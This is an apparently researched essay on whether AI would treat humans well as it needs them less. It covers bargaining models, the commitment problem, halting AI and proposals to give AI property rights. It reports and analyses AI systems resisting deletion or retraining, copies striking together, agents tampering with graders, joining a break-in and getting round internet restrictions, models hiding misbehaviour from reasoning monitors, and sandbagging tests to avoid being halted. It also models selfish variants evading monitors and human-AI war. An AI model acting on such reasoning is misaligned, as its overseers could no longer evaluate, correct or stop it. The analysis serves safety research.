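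These figures are less precise than they look because they depend on the units used to measure AI's goals. If the output of the AI with a capability of 100 were counted in hundreds, κ would be 1 and the minimum would be 0.24, although the AI itself would be the same. There is also no way to measure α in a real system. Mohseni therefore relies only on the direction of the result, which is that the required alignment approaches perfection as κ grows if the units are held fixed.

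Even this depends on AI having insatiable goals, meaning that the value it gets from extra resources keeps growing relative to what humans would get from them. The prime-hunting AI has such goals, but an AI with satiable goals would run out of uses for more resources and could leave the rest to humans without giving up anything it wants.

Mohseni simulated cases where AI was highly independent and had strong bargaining power, and where humans would lose a lot if bargaining failed. The median level of alignment (α) needed was 0.98 when the value of AI's goals grew with its capability, but 0.51 when it didn't. So much less alignment would be needed if AI's goals were satiable, though some would usually still be necessary.

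Growth could also help, as the last column of the table shows. If technology lets people live well on an ever smaller share of the world's resources, the required alignment stops rising. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that the share would keep shrinking for long, since people will always need some land, food and energy.

The writer Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. It would take little to satisfy people who want only a comfortable life, and an AI with limited goals could leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that people left alone would lose nothing by failing to reach a deal. But AI could make them poorer without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land and energy.

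Many people also want to be able to correct AI when it does something they don't like, and correction could prevent even an AI with modest goals from achieving them. The more likely human control is to lead to a correction, the harder it is for AI to accept. Suppose that people give as much weight to control as to consumption, and that AI has almost everything it wants and all the bargaining power. AI then needs an α of about 0.17 to accept human control if the chance of a correction is 10%, and about 0.64 if it is 90%.

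This result assumes that no amount of consumption could make up for losing all control. Barnett's argument still works for anyone who would be happy to live in comfort with no control.

AI might also care about the wrong thing. Developers can train it to improve something they can measure, such as how satisfied people say they are, which may be only loosely related to how well their lives are going. In the model, an AI with an α of 0.97 that cares about a measure only half of which reflects human welfare behaves like one with an α of 0.94. This small drop is enough to put the AI below the minimum α for a capability of 100.

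### Who would have the leverage?

All of this treats humans as one party, but only some people would supply things that AI needed, and most of them would have competitors.

Suppose AI needs technicians to run its power stations, and their work is worth 60 to it. If two equally good groups compete for the job, and each would get 20 without the job, the price falls to 20 and AI keeps the other 40. The technicians could get more only if they controlled a chokepoint, either because they had formed a union or because one group had a skill the other lacked.

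Mohseni calculated an example in which 5% of the population controls what AI depends on, such as chips. When θ is 0.9, this elite stays above its pre-AI baseline even if AI doesn't care about anyone. To stay above theirs, the other 95% need AI to have an α of 0.96. When θ is 0.5, they still need an α of 0.81.

The gap comes mainly from two further assumptions: the majority have less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more if bargaining failed. If their bargaining power and potential losses are the same as the elite's, the majority need no alignment at θ = 0.5. Still, the assumptions seem reasonable for people who are easy to replace. Governments that restrict AI by controlling chips do not automatically give ordinary people any leverage.

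AI workers can get better terms only if they act together and their employer has no good substitute for them. Imagine a company that earns 100 from the work of 1,000 copies of one model. If a single copy refuses to work until it gets a share of the profits, the company loses at most 0.1, and only until it starts another copy. If all 1,000 refuse together, the company loses whatever it can't earn by other means. The copies' leverage is then worth 30 if a rival model could earn the company 70, and 100 if no other model could do the job.

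Human workers find it hard to act together, because a union has to recruit members, agree on demands and discourage people from crossing the picket line. Copies of one model might coordinate without doing any of this, since they would tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves because they worry that a system able to coordinate with many copies would no longer have enough reason to prefer peaceful trade.

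There is some evidence that large groups of AI agents can act together without permission. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 OpenAI test with roughly 1,200 agents. Many of them tried to understand, fool or tamper with the system grading them, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These agents cooperated on a scale that human conspirators rarely manage, although they weren't on strike and about 500 of them didn't take part. The competing models in the vending-machine simulation cooperated much less reliably. Copies of the same model may cooperate better than competing models do, but two episodes aren't enough to establish this.

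Acting together also has a disadvantage for AI workers. If 1,000 copies run on the same servers and behave the same way, their owner can switch them all off at once and has good reason to distrust every one of them.

### Would competition favour AI that cares?

Even if developers built AI that cared about people, it would have to compete with AI that didn't. In Mohseni's model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that leaves a fifth of its resources to humans grows more slowly than one that leaves nothing, unless somebody punishes the selfish variant.

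Suppose monitors catch 80% of selfish variants and take away half of what they have. The expected penalty is 40%, which is more than the 20% disadvantage of caring, so the caring variants outcompete the selfish ones. If selfish variants get better at hiding and monitors catch only 30%, the expected penalty drops to 15% and the selfish variants take over.

The result is more fragile if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. With the 80% detection rate, monitoring works as long as selfish variants make up less than half of all AI. Above that point, so many monitors are selfish that detection gets worse, and the selfish variants spread until they replace the others. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

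Lo and Zhao, who study finance at MIT, found a way competition could favour helpful AI without any punishment. Copies of a model share the same software and often the same data centres, so one failure can knock out all of them. If people then restore only the systems that have helped them, a helpful model is more likely to survive a disaster, though it grows a little more slowly in ordinary years.

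Helping people is worthwhile insurance for AI only if people can tell which systems have helped them and AI can't restore itself. Even if AI depends on people, selfish systems can benefit without helping if people restore every system, or if helpful AI makes people richer and they spend the money on AI of all kinds. In the model, AI stops helping altogether if people are too bad at telling the systems apart or if AI gets too good at repairing itself.

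People also have to be willing to keep checking AI, which takes effort and benefits even those who leave it to others. Lo and Zhao find that if the benefits are shared equally, people who don't check do better than those who do, so checking dies out. They also find that harsher penalties can backfire when the checks are imperfect, because AI may gain more from learning to look helpful than from helping. In a 2025 experiment they cite, researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it.

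One result of their model is reassuring. If AI can't restore itself, a shrinking human population leaves it more exposed to failures, so AI also declines before it can drive humans to extinction. This result follows from the model's assumptions and isn't evidence about real systems, which don't yet reproduce on their own. Developers still decide which AI models to keep, and most have commercial reasons to drop one that cheats its users.

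### How dependent is AI now?

AI companies have published figures that may look like estimates of θ. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it added to its software in May. In September, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and humans still supervised the work. Help Net Security reported in September that OpenAI's agents had needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

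θ is what AI could produce if people stopped cooperating. Output can depend entirely on a small job that only people do, so a company where AI writes 80% of the code doesn't have a θ of 0.8. Even a model that wrote all the code in the world would stop running if nobody replaced a burnt-out electrical transformer.

θ also depends on how long the disagreement lasts. A data centre might run for days without people, but over several years its chips would fail and need replacing. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Humans run these companies, as well as the power stations, the mines and the grid. For a disagreement lasting years, θ is probably very close to zero today.

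AI's bargaining power could rise quickly if robots learned to do the physical work that data centres and chipmaking depend on, and progress in writing software is weak evidence of when that will happen. Most of the people who do this work now have little individual leverage because they can be replaced. For example, a data centre operator can hire a different electrician. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, has a great deal of leverage, and so do the governments that can restrict where it sells them.

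The best recent evidence about γ comes from the summer and autumn of 2026, when AI companies interrupted their own work. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

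These pauses show that people can still stop the most advanced systems. That gives humans leverage, and Mohseni's model suggests that they might want to use it before AI becomes independent and the terms get worse. But the pauses don't directly measure γ, because nobody was bargaining with the models and it isn't clear that the models had goals that the delay set back. The companies themselves lost time, and perhaps customers, by pausing.

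The companies also decided when the pauses began and ended, and most people had no say. A single company that pauses for two weeks can't make its competitors do the same. Pauses will become more disruptive as AI does more of the work. A company that stopped using AI in 2023 would have lost a convenient tool, but one that relied on it for most of its code and a quarter of its research would struggle to keep operating.

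## Could a shift in power cause conflict, and would property rights for AI prevent it?

If AI is going to need people less each year, people have a reason to stop it while they still can. An AI that expects them to try has a reason to act first. The two sides could end up in a conflict that leaves both worse off, even if neither wanted one.

Some writers think that giving AI systems the legal right to own property and make contracts could help prevent conflict. An AI with savings and customers would have something to lose, but it could also use its money to make itself harder to stop.

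### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so two sides that know roughly how it would end should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war between humans and AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so any division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than war.

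The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders would fail to reach such a deal. One reason is that each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may gain by bluffing. Another is that a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms later, which is known as the commitment problem.

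The example can be extended to two years, with 100 units to divide in each. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning a war this year, because they control the power stations. AI will have its own by next year, and humans' chance will fall to 10%. The winner of a war now would take everything in both years, but lasting damage would reduce the total to 80 units a year. Humans can therefore expect 0.9 × 160 = 144 units from fighting now.

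If humans keep the peace, the most AI can give them this year is 100. Next year, fighting would be worth only 8 to humans and 72 to AI. If the two sides equally split the 20 that peace saves, humans get 18 that year. Peace therefore gives humans at most 118 over the two years, which is less than they would get by attacking now.

AI can expect only 16 from the attack. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave humans 75 each year, because humans would get 150 in total and AI would get 50. But humans know that AI would have little reason to hand over 75 next year, when humans could get only 8 by fighting.

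Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to this mechanism, and stresses that the shift in power has to be large and fast. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 50%, they would get 50 next year. Peace could then bring them 150, more than 144, so they could do better by waiting.

Historians have explained some real wars this way. In 1914 some German leaders feared that within a few years Russia would be too strong to beat, though historians disagree about how much this fear mattered.

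Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the rights proposal, argues in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2026) that both of Fearon's problems are unusually likely between humans and AI. An AI's abilities are hard to measure and may jump suddenly, whereas armies grow more slowly and rivals can often count their tanks.

### Halting AI instead of fighting it

Humans could act early without starting a war by refusing to let AI become more capable. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. Humans and AI first reach an agreement. Humans can then halt progress and keep those terms, or let AI become more capable and independent, then bargain again. They halt if they expect the new terms to be worse for them.

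This can be wasteful. In one of his examples, humans start with all the resources and a welfare of about 0.95 on his scale. Better technology would later let them reach 0.95 with only 30% of the resources, while AI's capability would rise from 2 to 100, making the other 70% very valuable to it. A binding promise to give humans slightly more than 30% would make both sides better off. Without it, a strong AI would often give humans less than 30% later, so humans halt.

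Mohseni tried this example with many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. Humans halted wastefully in 65% of the combinations when AI didn't care about them at all, and in 86% when it put a weight of 0.8 on human welfare. The more caring AI had given humans a better deal at first, so they had more to lose, but it didn't care enough to stay generous once it was much more capable. Wasteful halting disappeared only once the weight was slightly above 0.995. These percentages describe one example and aren't forecasts, but they suggest that moderately good alignment might not solve the problem.

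In the model, if AI can make a binding promise in the first period about a later division, humans never halt when both sides could do better by continuing. But it is hard to build a commitment that will bind a party that may later be clever enough to get around it. The two sides must also bargain over the terms of the promise, so Mohseni recommends settling them while humans can still halt.

Humans would also have to know when to halt AI, and AI might hide its abilities to avoid being halted. Suppose humans halt any AI that does very well in tests. If being allowed to continue is worth 100 to a capable AI, and testers catch 60% of those that hide their abilities, hiding has an expected benefit of 40. The AI is better off hiding as long as the drawbacks to it are smaller than that. This applies whether or not the AI cares about humans, because either kind wants to continue. So underperforming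 on purpose isn't necessarily a sign of bad intentions. Mohseni assumes here that very capable systems are fairly rare, since humans would otherwise distrust every low score. He concludes that the decision to halt shouldn't depend on capability alone.

In these models humans decide together, but a country that halted by itself might only fall behind one that didn't. The commitment problem could also arise between the two countries. If one expected the other's AI to give it a decisive military advantage, it might attack the other's data centres first. Property rights for AI would do very little to prevent such an attack.

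### The game under present law

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes humans and AI towards conflict because it treats AI as property. A company has good reason to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, and the law lets it do so. The AI can't pursue its own goals if its owner deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. The company benefits from the replacement, but the AI might retaliate against anyone likely to side with the company, which could mean nearly everyone.

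They simplify this into a game in which each side can either attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking means shutting AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For AI, it means doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

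If AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving it alone. If AI leaves them alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Humans therefore do better by attacking whatever AI does, and AI does better by attacking whatever humans do. So both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leads to a result that is worse for both.

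The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. The model assumes that a surprise attack benefits the attacker and that defending is hard. If a lone attacker got 2,500 instead of 5,000, leaving each other alone would be stable without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their model describes future AI that might win a conflict but couldn't be sure of it, rather than today's systems, which they think people can reliably control.

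### Why simpler legal changes might fail

The threat of legal punishment for attacking people does very little to deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing left to lose.

Another option is to give AI a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make it work mostly for them, but would have to treat it somewhat better. In one version of the game, an AI that obeys gets 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Neither side would gain by changing course, so there is a kind of peace.

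This arrangement is fragile. Suppose a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. AI needs more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this to leaving AI alone. Together they need more than 4,000, so 3,999 isn't enough. The right also transfers something from humans to AI, so AI would expect humans to withdraw it as soon as that became profitable.

The two sides couldn't rely on a peace treaty either, because if AI broke it and won the war, no court would be left to enforce it.

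### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein want humans and AI to make many small deals rather than one enormous one, because a court can enforce a contract for a vaccine or a month of computing.

Without contract law, each small deal would be a prisoner's dilemma. An honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3, but a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5. If the seller can sue, cheating brings only 2, so both keep the bargain. AI would also need property rights, since a payment is worthless to an AI if the AI's owner can take the payment away. It would need the right to sue for harm too, because otherwise people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

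Both sides can still attack, which ends all trade and gives a lone attacker 5,000. But after 1,667 honest trades each side has earned 5,001, so peace is worth more than attacking alone and becomes a stable outcome.

Salib and Goldstein leave out that people usually value later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including this would generally just mean more trades were needed, which is too optimistic. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 300. The total can reach 5,000 only if the value falls by less than 0.06% per trade. With one trade a day, this allows a discount of about 20% a year, which is plenty, but with one a month it allows only 0.7%. Trades that grew more valuable over time would help.

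A more serious problem is that an attack in this model sets the attacker's total to 5,000, regardless of its earlier earnings. A real attacker would probably keep much of its earlier profit, so its reason not to attack should be the trade still to come. An AI that had made a million honest trades, but expected to make only 100 more, would gain 300 by keeping the peace and 5,000 by attacking.

War remains possible even with plenty of trade ahead. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The game has become a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein think rights could help here too, by showing AI that humans intend to trade.

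Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less violence today between Hindus and Muslims where the two groups had long traded. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on countries found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict.

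Trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany were trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The evidence on whether trade prevents war comes from groups of people who had similar abilities and continued to need each other, so it is a much weaker guide to what happens when one side becomes able to do without the other.

### Would rights make AI too strong?

The central objection to the proposal is that AI could use its rights to become rich, then buy enough chips, robots and power stations to stop needing humans. Trade would then have kept the peace only until AI was sure it would win a conflict.

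Salib and Goldstein take this seriously, and say that rights would increase the danger only if three things were true:

1. The AI that receives them is moderately powerful. People could control a weaker one anyway, and a much stronger one could defeat them with or without rights.
2. It can use its rights to become significantly more powerful.
3. It becomes so powerful that attacking humans would cost it almost nothing and trading with them would bring it almost nothing.

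They add that a moderately powerful AI without rights would try to take over anyway, so rights would at worst postpone a conflict. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to meet the third condition. It would have to win before people could destroy what it wanted, and it would have to gain nothing from human work, which comparative advantage might keep useful for a long time.

The first two conditions are less reassuring than they look. The proposal is designed for moderately powerful AI, so the first condition holds wherever rights would matter. The second probably holds too, because in the standard example of a trade, AI receives computing power as payment. That leaves the third condition, which is met roughly when AI becomes independent.

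The claim that rights can only postpone conflict also depends on the table being right. If people could have kept a moderately powerful AI under control for another twenty years without giving it rights, granting them might create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

Mohseni thinks the third condition will eventually hold. He objects that rights support peace only while AI gains more from trade than from breaking the law, and that its gains from trade with humans fall to zero as it learns to manage without them.

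In the two-year example, whether trade prevents war depends on whether AI will still need humans next year. Suppose trade adds 20 units in each year of peace. Humans can then get up to 120 this year. Next year peace is worth 40 more than war, so they get 8 plus half of 40, or 28. Their total is 148, more than the 144 they expect from fighting, so trade prevents the war. But if AI stops needing them next year, they get only 18 then, and their total falls to 138, so they attack now, while trade is still going well.

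Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade avoids the problem of shifting power because it makes both sides richer. On these numbers, trade avoids the problem only if it lasts and humans keep a decent share of the gains.

### Duties, defences and timing

Salib and Goldstein propose to keep AI from reaching that point by attaching duties to its rights. The law could forbid an AI to improve its own abilities without human oversight, or to spend money on weapons or political influence. It could also stop AI from getting better at jobs that people still do best, though people would then lose the benefit of AI doing them. AI systems would have to report how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of themselves.

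Rights make such duties enforceable, since a court can fine an AI that owns something or ban it from a market. The fine would depend on how much the violation had helped the AI escape control. An AI that secretly spent $1 million improving itself would deserve a heavy penalty even if it had harmed nobody yet.

An AI that owns property can be fined, which is an advantage over threatening an AI that has nothing. But somebody has to detect the violation and collect the fine, and both would become harder as the AI grew richer and more capable. A rule against buying political influence would also be hard to enforce against a company whose software half the government used.

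Their second remedy is to strengthen human defences. A switch to turn off every copy of a dangerous AI may be impossible to build, but one that worked half the time would still make an attack risky. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt AI more than humans, who can do most of their computing on ordinary chips. The plan resembles nuclear deterrence, and someone might likewise trigger it by mistake or sabotage it. It would also stop working if AI built chip factories that people couldn't reach.

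Salib and Goldstein also want to grant AI rights as soon as it can use them sensibly and before it is dangerous. People could take everything a weak AI produces, so sharing gains they could have kept would be a way of showing that they meant to cooperate. A more powerful AI might then have less reason to fear people.

Granting AI property rights early would give it longer to save, and the rights might be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would quickly unite to withdraw them if an AI did something frightening. They may well be right, but this weakens the rest of their argument, because a law-abiding AI could then lose everything over what another AI had done. An AI that expected this would have less reason to trust its rights.

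### Would AI protect human property to protect its own?

Guive defends property rights for AI without assuming that AI will need human workers. He points out that Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take all of it and easily win the war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards, and people would stop investing. If many AI systems owned property, each might protect human property for the same reason, even if humans did no useful work.

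He also thinks rights would make humans and AI less likely to form opposing camps. Enslaved people have sometimes killed free people indiscriminately when they rebelled, as in Haiti in 1804. AI systems with no rights would share a grievance against humans, whereas systems that owned businesses might have more in common with their human partners than with one another.

The weakness of the argument is that governments have often taken one group's property without scaring everyone else out of doing business. Russia's economy kept growing for years after the state broke up Yukos. The American South protected white people's property while it treated black people as property. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, because they couldn't recover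 a loan if the Inquisition arrested the borrower. The seizures damaged confidence, as Guive would predict, but the Inquisition still lasted for almost three centuries.

AI systems might therefore agree to respect one another's property but not that of humans. The two groups would be easy to tell apart, so if humans lost their property, an AI might not worry about losing its own next. Guive recognises this danger, and thinks it would be greatest if a powerful and separate society of AI systems appeared suddenly, and much smaller if many kinds of AI joined the human economy gradually.

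His argument also fails if one AI becomes so powerful that it doesn't need to cooperate with anyone. He puts the chance of AI improving its own software rapidly enough for this at 5 to 10%. Past evidence suggests about an even chance that research will speed itself up once AI does it, but he expects a shortage of chips and new data to slow it down. Since he last revised the essay in January 2026, Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads has risen sharply. That is a reason to be less confident that the chance is so low, though it doesn't show that there will be runaway progress.

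Robin Hanson made a related argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mainly want neighbours who respect their property. If the robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, they would have a reason to keep it working.

Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce the law. Once humans can't, the enforcer must be another AI, or something built into the AI systems themselves. People would then depend on that enforcer being on their side, which is the alignment problem again. Guive and Hanson could answer that no single enforcer is needed if each AI gains by punishing thieves. This works if AI systems see theft from humans as a threat to themselves, which again depends on where they would draw the line.

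Matthew Barnett relies less on enforcement. He thinks an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argues that an AI with a lawful way to get what it wants would lose less by using it than by going to war. An AI with insatiable goals might still prefer to take what humans have.

### Facts and values

Much of this disagreement is about facts that nobody knows yet. Salib and Goldstein disagree with Mohseni mainly about how long AI would gain from trading with humans. Whether Guive is right depends on how well AI systems could coordinate and how suddenly they become powerful. Researchers could study some of this now, for example by testing whether agents that can lose their savings break fewer rules than agents with nothing to lose, but the results might not carry over to much more capable systems.

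Barnett and Mohseni disagree partly about whether AI will have modest goals, which is a question of fact. Other disagreements are about values and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, such as whether a comfortable life without control over AI would be good enough. Property rights might greatly reduce the risk of a violent takeover while letting most of the economy pass to AI. Someone who cares above all about human survival could accept that, but someone who thinks humans should remain in charge of their future might prefer to halt AI, even if that meant giving up a great deal.

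People also disagree about whether AI's interests matter for their own sake. Mohseni calls a halt inefficient if continuing could have made AI better off without making humans worse off. Someone who thinks AI's goals have no moral weight wouldn't regard AI's missed gain as a loss. Salib and Goldstein try to avoid the question by defending rights only as a way to keep humans safe. But they would also deny AI any right to reproduce or general right to privacy, and they acknowledge that safety may not be all that matters if AI turns out to have a welfare of its own.
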